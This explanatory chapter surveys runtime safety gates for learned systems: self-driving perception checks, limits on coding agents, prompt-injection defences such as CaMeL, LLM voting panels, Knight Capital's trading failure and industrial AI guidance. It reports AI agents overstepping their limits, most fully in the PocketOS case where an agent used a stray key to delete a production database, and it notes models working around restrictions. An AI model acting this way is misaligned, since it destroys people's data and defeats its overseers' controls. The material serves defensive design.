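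RSS calculates its gaps from the positions and speeds that the car's perception software reports. If the software misses a broken-down lorry, the gate has no gap to check and permits full speed. The Cruise car had the same weakness, because it chose its fallback using the object tracking that had got the woman's position wrong.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems, using different kinds of sensor, should be able to detect every object. If each subsystem misses a dangerous object once in about 30,000 hours and their errors are independent, both miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each subsystem for the one-in-30,000 rate is also easier than testing the whole system for the one-in-a-billion rate. But heavy rain or glare can affect several sensors together, and the calculation then fails because the errors are not independent.

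Perception Simplex instead applies Sha's Simplex design to detecting obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model that drives the car and a separate safety layer that looks for obstacles in the lidar data with a conventional geometric algorithm. If the safety layer finds a dangerous obstacle that the model has missed, it brings the car to a full stop.

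Engineers can prove which obstacles the algorithm will find. It always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 m, it finds an obstacle 0.7 m high from 50 m away. A car that responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 50 m from about 18 m/s (65 km/h). For an obstacle 0.4 m high the distance is only 20 m, and the speed limit falls to about 11 m/s (39 km/h). The smallest obstacle that matters therefore determines how fast the car may go.

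The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It would not have covered the woman the Nissan threw into the Cruise car's lane. A lidar detector also could not have reliably found her underneath, where the car's body blocked the sensors' view.

Perception Simplex also brakes too often. Its safety layer cannot identify which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop for a car parked in the next lane. The learned model usually detects the lanes correctly, but safety standards do not allow a safety layer to use unverified information from a learned model.

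### Synergistic Simplex: when the monitor may use the model

Synergistic Simplex relaxes this ban under conditions that Bansal and colleagues define formally. The safety layer may use a model output only if the function that produces it is independent of the function the layer is checking. Two functions are independent if neither depends on the other's output, directly or through other steps. Lane detection is independent of obstacle detection in this sense, so the safety layer may use the detected lanes. It may not use the output of a step that feeds the obstacle detector, such as shared image processing, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its check. The design also excludes outputs that come after obstacle detection, because the proof does not cover them.

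With lane information, the safety layer can respond in proportion to the danger. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores those further away.

If only the obstacle detector fails, both designs are equally safe. They differ when lane detection fails too. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action by the model, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. With both functions faulty, the probability of an unsafe action is

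- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ for the model alone,
- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

If *f*₁ and *f*₃ are 0.5 and *f*₂ is 0.9, these come to 95, 50 and 72.5 percent. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because neither design is guaranteed to be safe when lane detection fails, and a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway.

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. In the tests, one neural network, TransFuser++, detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output fed into the other, but glare could spoil both, and lanes from this network would not meet the stricter advice on independent checks.

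Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the driving simulator CARLA. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying commands that the model had given on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| | Model alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
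| Average time of completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

Synergistic Simplex avoided most of the needless stops. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 26 percent, so the case for safety depends on the proof and its assumptions.

The safety layer also sends information back to the planner. When it rejects an action, it reports which constraint the action broke and requests another. If the new action fails too, the car brakes. Retrying adds no risk here, because the proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action. TransFuser++ cannot accept such constraints, so the team tested this part of the design in another simulator, nuPlan. The car got past an obstacle in its lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. The two parts have not yet run together in one car.

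### Commands that are safe now but ruin the trip

All these gates check whether the car will hit something. A command can pass that check and still make the journey impossible, for example by taking the car past the last exit before a road closure. Waymo's cars on 4 July may be another example, since they could creep forward in traffic without hitting anything and still run out of charge.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a second test to the gate. The mission consists of checkpoints the car must pass, a destination, areas it must avoid and a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the gate predicts the next few steps and checks whether the car would remain safe and still be able to complete the mission. If either condition fails, the gate switches to a fallback that keeps to the lane and slows down.

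In simulation tests of the new gate, the car received faulty commands, such as ones that skipped a checkpoint. In 108 runs for each method, the car completed its mission 44 percent of the time without a gate and 73 percent of the time with the new one. With a Simplex gate that checked only driving safety, the completion rate was also 44 percent, and none of the mission faults were detected. The new gate took 0.08 milliseconds per step. In a smaller trial with a learned controller, it raised the success rate from 28 to 75 percent.

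The gate worked better when it predicted several steps ahead. With one step, the car succeeded in 52 percent of runs and used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it succeeded in 72 percent of runs and used the fallback about five times per run. Predicting eight steps ahead brought almost no further gain. In separate runs without faults, the gate rejected between 1 and 11 percent of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

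Most of the remaining failures came from the fallback. Thirty runs with the new gate failed, and the fallback had taken over in every one. The gate detected the mission fault late or missed it in only nine. The car broke a driving safety limit in 24, and 21 took place in dense traffic, where slowing down and keeping to the lane was often not enough to recover.

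## Software agents: limiting what a language model can change

On 24 April 2026, a software agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. A software agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it generates can change files, run programs or send commands to other companies' computers. Customers depend on the production system, so developers try out changes on a separate copy, called staging, which is where the agent was working.

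The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on the servers of Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the company had recovered the data.

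### How one command reached the database

The two accounts agree on most of the chain:

1. During a routine job in staging, the agent ran into a credential (a password or key) that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked for.
2. It searched for a key to Railway's systems and found one in a file unrelated to the job.
3. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but the key also carried the right to delete storage.
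4. The agent sent one delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The API required no confirmation and deleted the volume at once.
5. The volume held production data.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated text attributing the deletion to a guess that it would affect only staging. That explanation came from the same model, so it is weak evidence of what caused the command.

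Crane writes that every Railway key carries full rights, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered keys limited to a single workspace or project. He says PocketOS's key was of the broadest type, though Railway's process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts may be largely right, because the narrower keys limit where a key works but not what it can do there, which is the limit Crane wanted. A key limited to the production environment would have been enough for the work on domains, but it could apparently still have deleted the production volume.

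Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

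More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in. Crane had alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay seems to have come before the technical work began.

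### Who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor for advertising protections that failed and Railway for its broad keys, its instant deletion and its backups. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), suggests that much of the online reaction blamed Crane instead. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. Crane says nobody made that decision, because the agent found the key by itself. Abdelwahab points to the agent's misreading of its task but concedes that Railway's API lacked the protection its website had. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

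The model's bad proposal was the only step in this failure that nobody could have ruled out in advance. The companies controlled the other steps. Railway could have delayed the deletion, as its website already did. PocketOS could have kept the key away from the agent and stored a recent backup elsewhere. Cursor could have required approval before the agent sent the command. Any one of these measures would probably have saved the data or made the loss brief.

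Other agents have since caused similar losses. In September 2026, one deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes while rebuilding a test environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) identifies the agent as Anthropic's Claude Code. In October, an agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a Swedish television show, and the backup system had also failed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

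### Why an instruction is not a gate

PocketOS had put safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor adds its own rules to the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts work. One rule, as the agent quoted it, banned destructive commands in git (a program that keeps the history of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, though most people would have understood the rule's purpose.

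Better wording would not have enabled the rule to block an action. A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and whatever it reads later as text, and all of it influences what the model generates next. An instruction makes some outputs less likely, but nothing checks the output against the instruction before the system acts on it. Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits built into the API and its keys. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that prompting and training give some protection against hostile text but no guarantee.

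Testing how an agent behaves does not replace a gate either, although Cooper's first public reply to Crane included "We have evals for this". *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that in most of the cases it describes, Anthropic's models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A limit therefore has to hold even when the model tries to get around it.

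### Limits outside the model

The oldest of these limits is the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the rights its task requires. For an agent, the keys within its reach decide what those rights are. If *K* is the set of keys the agent can find and *P(k)* the set of actions that key *k* permits, the agent can take any action in

⋃ *P(k)*, over all *k* in *K*.

PocketOS meant this set to contain work on staging. One forgotten key added every action in its Railway account.

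The table shows which link in the PocketOS chain each limit would have broken.

| Limit | Link it would have broken | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow keys | 3: a key for domains could not have deleted storage | Harm within the key's rights, such as removing a domain in use |
| A list of permitted operations | 4: deletion would not have been on the list | Any other route to the API |
| Separate test and production systems | 2 and 5: no key within reach would have worked on production | Damage to the test system |
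| Delayed deletion | 4 and 6: PocketOS could have undone the command | Harm that nobody notices in time |
| Spending limits | None, because deleting a volume costs nothing | Everything that is cheap |
| Approval for actions that cannot be undone | 4: a person would have seen the command first | People who approve without looking |

A list of permitted operations works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Wan and colleagues set the same requirement in their aircraft research, that the model have no other route to the actuator. Railway offers such a list through its MCP server, which connects agents to its platform using a common standard for AI tools. Users choose which projects an agent may reach, and the keys expire quickly and are not kept on the user's disk. An agent can still choose the wrong operation from the list, and one that finds an old key can bypass the list, so Abdelwahab's conclusion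 that an agent cannot go rogue there is too strong.

Keeping systems separate also depends on what each key can access. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its key worked in both staging and production. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what the company would change. One reply called for keys with limited scope. Another said users should be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. This is sensible advice, but it relies on everyone remembering where they have put their keys.

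Delayed deletion helps because nobody has to recognise a bad command before it runs. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those made through the API, and has delayed the deletion of backups too. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, but a company that closes for the weekend would not notice in time if an agent deleted an archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, because the deletion would become final at 5 p.m. on Sunday. The delay should be longer than the longest period in which nobody checks, and the agent's key must not be able to shorten it. Delayed deletion does not help when an agent sends private data to the wrong person, because the sender cannot take back what someone has already read.

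A spending limit is a cumulative budget, like the 500 euros a day for a purchasing program in the first section. It can stop an agent that keeps renting servers or placing orders. A similar budget for deletions would not have protected PocketOS unless it was set to zero, because a single deletion caused the damage.

Approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot use. Crane suggests making a person type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. An agent can also type the name, and it can answer an email if it has access to the mailbox, so a message to a separate phone is safer. The approval software can also fail. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

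When a gate refuses a command, a coding agent can usually stop and ask for help, and an unfinished job rarely hurts anyone. But a job that stops halfway can do harm, for instance if it has moved only half of a company's records. Railway's website avoids this by holding all changes until the user has reviewed the whole set and pressed a button to apply them. Railway's own agent does the same for destructive operations.

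### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Agents can also be attacked, though nobody attacked PocketOS. Many agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and these can contain instructions that the model then follows. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Detectors for hostile text make these attacks harder, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the detectors are often models themselves, which an attacker may also deceive.

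"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" proposes instead that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build such a system.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
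| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Change a value that the second model extracts |
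| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the content of a planned action |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, before the removal |

All six designs give up some usefulness. For example, a customer service agent that can choose from only three actions cannot help with a problem that needs a different one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

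CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, combines a fixed program with labels on the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. For example, a user might ask an agent to find Bob's email address in a channel of messages and tell him about a meeting at 3 p.m.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but none of the messages, and writes a short program with three steps: read the messages, extract the address, send the note.
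2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and reads the messages.
3. A quarantined model without tools extracts the address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the note goes out, a policy (a short piece of code) examines the action and the labels, and allows or denies it.

A hostile message can put a false address into step 3, but it cannot add a fourth step. The policy determines whether the agent can send anything to that address. A policy that forbids sending to any address taken from the messages blocks the attack, but it also blocks the note to Bob, whose real address comes from the messages too. If the policy allows any address in the company's directory, Bob gets the note, but a hostile message could still redirect it to the wrong colleague. As with the chlorine limits, the designers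 have to balance needless interventions against harm that gets through.

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against tool-using agents, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Its performance on the test's tasks stayed comparable to that of other systems. Performance is likely to drop more in work where each step depends on what the agent has just read. A fixed plan would probably have saved PocketOS's database, because the program would have failed at the mismatched credential and stopped. But it would also have stopped at every harmless surprise, and developers want a coding agent to handle many of those surprises itself. Of the six patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match only the dual model to their example software engineering agent.

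### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL checks actions against its policies one at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues show why this is not enough with two example policies for a team that responds to cyberattacks. The first requires the agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent breaks this rule by failing to act, so checking individual actions cannot catch the violation. The second forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL can enforce this rule, but it may not detect a missing approval until the end of a long and expensive job.

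Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any of it runs. It turns the program into a diagram of states and possible moves, and a model checker (software that examines every path through such a diagram) looks for a path that breaks a policy. The policies use temporal logic, as the robot shields did. For example,

AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

means that on every path, at every point, the agent sends money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. A value calculated from several others gets the label of the least trusted one. If the checker finds a bad path, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model, which then tries to repair the program.

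Nikolaou and colleagues tested this method on policies from AgentDojo and from the work of security teams, and found that it can check a broad range of such rules in advance. But it can also reject safe programs, because it treats every loop as if it may run any number of times. CaMeL still checks rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, while the program runs.

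### A panel of models as the gate

Some dangerous changes are hard to describe in a rule. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, June 2026) proposes that a panel of language models vote on each change to a company's servers, databases or access rights. The agent requesting the change does not have permission to make it. It submits the evidence it used and a contract stating what it will change and which conditions must still hold afterwards. Only a gate can carry out the change, and only with a valid set of signed votes.

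The size of the panel depends on the risk, a number from 0 to 1:

*R* = 1 − (1 − max(*BP*, *γI*, *λD*))(1 − *ηU*).

*B* is the share of the system affected, *P* the privilege required, *I* how hard the change is to undo, *D* how sensitive the data are and *U* how incomplete the evidence is. The company chooses the weights *γ*, *λ* and *η*. Suppose an agent wants to permanently delete one small volume that holds no sensitive data, so *I* is 1 and *BP* is only 0.1. With *γ* = 0.9, *η* = 0.4 and *U* = 0.5, the risk is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Because the formula takes the maximum of the factors, the risk is high even though the volume is small. An average would have given a lower score.

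Each panel member has a role, such as database administrator or backup reviewer, and votes in a closed environment from which it cannot change anything. The change passes if

∑ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≥ *τ*,

summed over the members who approve, where *w*ᵢ is a member's weight and *c*ᵢ a measure of confidence based on its past accuracy. The threshold *τ* rises with the risk. If three members of weight 1 approve with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the sum is 2.6, which is too low for a threshold of 3. Members in critical roles can also veto a change.

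He and Yu wrote 500 test cases, set some aside to tune the system and left out the ambiguous ones when they measured safety.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel with one kind of model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel gave about two wrong approvals in 600 trials (120 unsafe cases, five runs each). Low-risk changes went to two members and took a median of 1.45 seconds, and high-risk ones went to seven and took 4.12 seconds. He and Yu compare these times with an assumed 12 minutes for a human reviewer.

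A panel with one kind of model did no better than an agent reviewing its own work, which supports the field's case for independence. Different models can still share training data and make the same mistakes. When He and Yu simulated members that always made errors together, the mixed panel approved 8.4 percent of unsafe changes. The members also have to read the contract, so hostile text in it could mislead them.

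The fixed rules did so badly partly because they could use only the request itself. For example, they could not detect that a volume held the only backup that could restore the company's database. A rule that counted the remaining backups would catch this case, and the contracts can include such conditions. The cases came from templates, and He and Yu decided which changes counted as unsafe, so the panel may do worse on a real company's changes. It would be reasonable to let plain rules block any unsafe change they can express and use the panel for the rest.

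### Where the limits run out

A gate can lower a chlorine dose to its limit, but it can only allow or block an agent's command, just as it can only accept or reject a classifier's label. In an example from He and Yu, an agent clearing disk space deletes a folder of backups called "active" because it takes the word to mean backups still in progress, when these are the only backups that work. A command to delete old backups would have been harmless, yet it may differ from the harmful one by a single word. There is no simple measure of how close a command is to doing harm, which is one reason to follow the official advice against using language models for safety decisions in industrial plants.

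The gate should therefore judge a command by its effect, though working out that effect takes care. The agent that deleted 48,000 files was working through a test folder containing junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, and it followed them into the live files. A gate that checked folder names against an approved list might well have allowed the deletions, because the file paths would have gone through the test folder. To block them, the gate would have had to work out where each file was actually stored.

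Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. An agent that may both read customer records and send emails can leak the records. CaMeL's labels can catch this because they follow the data from one step to the next. In other cases, the steps are days apart. Suppose one agent cuts the time a company keeps its backups from 30 days to one to save money, and a week later another agent deletes a table that seems unused. Either step alone would be easy to fix, but by the time somebody misses the table, no backup contains it. Checking each agent's plan separately would not reveal the problem, but a rule about the state of the system could, such as one that forbids deleting any table without a backup that will last another 30 days.

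Asking a person to decide helps only while that person is paying attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and He and Yu expect the same of anyone who reviews dozens of harmless requests an hour. Suppose a developer's agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. At 15 seconds each, the requests take 50 minutes a day, and on average the developer approves harmless ones for ten working days before a dangerous one arrives, by which time approving is a habit. If narrow keys and delayed deletion make most of these requests unnecessary, perhaps two a day remain. The developer can then spend five minutes on each, checking details such as the volume, the customers who depend on it and the date of its last separate backup if the request includes them.

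## When rules require limits: share trading, industrial plants and EU law

PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each decide what limits to put on a software agent, but since 2011 a federal rule has required stockbrokers in the United States to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. In August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because it had not connected its limits to anything that could stop an order.

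Knight's software followed fixed rules that programmers had written, rather than using machine learning, and one of its servers was running an old version of those rules. The case still matters for learned models because this kind of gate checks only the orders, and a faulty model could send the same ones.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. The program at fault, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent them to the market as one or more "child" orders. The failure took nine years to develop:

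1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
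4. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, it went on sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

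Knight had some warning. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too. Returning to the previous version is a common software fallback, but here the previous version contained the fault. A fallback needs testing whenever the system around it changes, even if it has worked for years.

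### What the market access rule requires

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders through the broker's connection. Their systems must be reasonably designed to block

- orders whose price or size is outside set limits, whether singly or over a short period,
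- orders that look like duplicates, and
- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on credit or capital.

The rule contains no dollar amounts, so each broker chooses its own limits, much as the FDA leaves insulin dose limits to manufacturers. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

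The broker must also keep control of the checks, since a customer in a hurry has a reason to loosen them. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer only if the customer is also a broker, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. For aircraft, Wan and colleagues similarly require that the model have no influence that could loosen its limits.

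Knight had several checks, and none of them stopped the orders.

| What Knight had | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Error checks on orders before they reached SMARS | The fault was inside SMARS |
| A cap that kept prices within 9.5 percent of the best market price | It did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | Nothing stopped orders when the account passed the limit |
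| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders that were still waiting to be filled |
| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy |

A gate has to come after the last component that can change an action. SMARS created the child orders, so a check on the parent orders could not catch the excess ones. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it would have been enough to stop them. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and SMARS sends child orders of 100 shares each, this comparison rejects the eleventh. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not send this information to SMARS.

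The rule had been in force for a year by then. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Why a limit on the total catches more

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no sensible limit on the size of a single order would have rejected them. Knight sent millions of orders, and the danger came from their total, as it did with the capped insulin doses.

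A limit on the total works however small the orders are. Let *P* be the value of the firm's positions, *O* the value of orders it has sent that are not yet filled, and *v* the value of a new order. With a total limit of *C*, the gate admits the order only if

*P* + *O* + *v* ≤ *C*.

Suppose *C* is $100 million, the firm's positions are worth $99 million, and a faulty program sends 50 orders of $1 million before the market has filled any of them. A gate that includes *O* would admit only one order, while a gate that leaves it out would admit all 50, and the positions could reach $149 million.

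*P* also has to add purchases and short sales together, because a program that buys and sells wildly can look almost balanced if one is subtracted from the other. Knight's purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion, but the difference between them was only $0.35 billion.

On average, Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a total limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, and if the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been around $7 million. The stop needs to be automatic because a person who took five minutes to find the right switch would have let the positions reach about $740 million. These are rough estimates, since the positions probably did not grow evenly.

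Blocking orders does not remove the positions a firm already has. It can also do harm, for example if a firm has bought shares for a customer and the gate blocks the sale meant to offset the risk. A gate can allow for this by still accepting orders that reduce the firm's total position.

### Learned trading models under the same rule

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines market access by whether a firm is a member or subscriber of a trading venue, so a neural network's orders must pass the same checks as a conventional program's. The rule suits learned models because a broker can cap a model's total exposure without being able to explain any of its trades.

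FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that firms should work out which rules apply before they deploy generative AI. AI agents that act on their own may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can access.

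Firms should have financial controls on market access that suit their business and should document any adjustments they make during the day, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. These records would show whether staff make a model's limit ineffective by raising it every time the model reaches it.

Limits on price, size and exposure do little against market manipulation. In spoofing, a trader places orders they plan to cancel, to mislead others about demand. A model trained only to make a profit might learn to do this without anyone intending it, and each order could be small and reasonably priced. Brokers therefore also have to look for patterns across many orders. FINRA criticises firms that miss patterns across several days or customers, and firms that set their alert thresholds too high or too low to detect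 meaningful activity. These reviews usually happen after the trade, so they can stop a model from repeating the manipulation but may not prevent it the first time.

### Industrial plants: voluntary advice on falling back

International advice on AI in industrial plants has become more specific since 2022, though it remains voluntary. In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested placing components that do not learn, such as if-then rules, around a model to limit its effect on the wider system. In their 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners also called for restrictions on an AI component's actions, with "non-AI fail-safes if necessary".

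In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies explained what this means for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The table applies four of their recommendations to an invented example, a steam boiler in which a model adjusts the fuel valve.

| Recommendation | The boiler |
|---|---|
| Set safe operating bounds | Steam pressure must stay between 8 and 10 bar |
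| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | The old controller takes over if the pressure differs from the model's prediction by more than 0.5 bar for two minutes |
| Add points at which a person can intervene | An engineer must approve any change the model makes to the control program |
| Plan for new failure states | Staff practise what to do if the model freezes, answers late or loses its connection |

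The threshold for handing over control is separate from the plant's operating bounds because it measures how far the model's predictions are from the sensor readings. At 9 bar, the boiler is well within its bounds, but if the model predicted 8.3, something is wrong with the model, the sensor or the boiler, and the old controller should take over while there is still time. CISA also recommends that staff learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses.

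Adding a model creates new failure states, even if the model is good. Engineers who already had to plan for a stuck valve or a broken controller now also need to know what the valve does if the connection drops halfway through a change, and who will notice. CISA wants plants to put these answers, including how to bypass or replace the AI system, in their existing safety and emergency procedures, where operators will look for them.

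The operators also need to know how many of their alarms are false. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 readings a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, while a real fault occurs once in 100 days. Staff then receive about 1,000 false alarms for every real fault and will soon stop investigating alarms.

CISA expects that plants may move from fixed setpoints towards detectors that recognise more complicated faults. Such a detector could catch a combination of readings that no single limit covers, but keeping the plain pressure limit as well would be sensible.

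The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants because they can produce plausible but false information. They say these models typically run in a company's business systems, possibly using data exported from the plant. They prefer that the plant send data out without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. The model then has no direct way to control a valve, though an operator who trusts its advice can still act on it.

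CISA states that following the document is voluntary for operators. It also warns that current AI standards mostly cover office computing, which leaves plants with few standards to certify a system against.

### ADMITBench: putting advice through gates

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the advice language models give to plant operators, because a model can correctly identify a fault and still recommend a dangerous response. The test turns each answer into a structured record, with the proposed action, the evidence for it and the model's authority to propose it. A program then puts the record through five gates. The examples in the table concern a chemical reactor that has lost its cooling.

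| Gate | Question | How advice could fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | It names a valve the plant does not have |
| T1 | Is the evidence reliable? | It depends on a flow sensor already marked as suspect |
| T2 | Does the model understand the danger well enough? | It treats the fault as a threat to product quality and misses the overheating |
| T3 | May this model propose this action now? | It orders a valve change although it may only advise |
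| T4 | Are the predicted physical effects acceptable? | The extra cooling would arrive too late |

A record that fails any gate gets no score. Records that pass get a weighted score, in which the physical effects count for 30 percent, the quality of the action and its usefulness for 20 percent each, and the evidence and the understanding of the danger for 15 percent each. If records that fail a gate were also scored this way, a forbidden action with a zero for the quality of the action and full marks elsewhere would score 0.80, higher than a permitted action that scored 0.75 on everything.

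The gates also allow for cases where the model cannot identify what is wrong. Advice to hold, check a reading or call someone more senior can pass if the situation requires it. In one test case, on a distillation column, the model has too little authority to act, so the correct output is to escalate the decision. A model's authority can shrink during an emergency, for instance when sensors become unreliable, but a request for more authority in the model's output cannot increase it.

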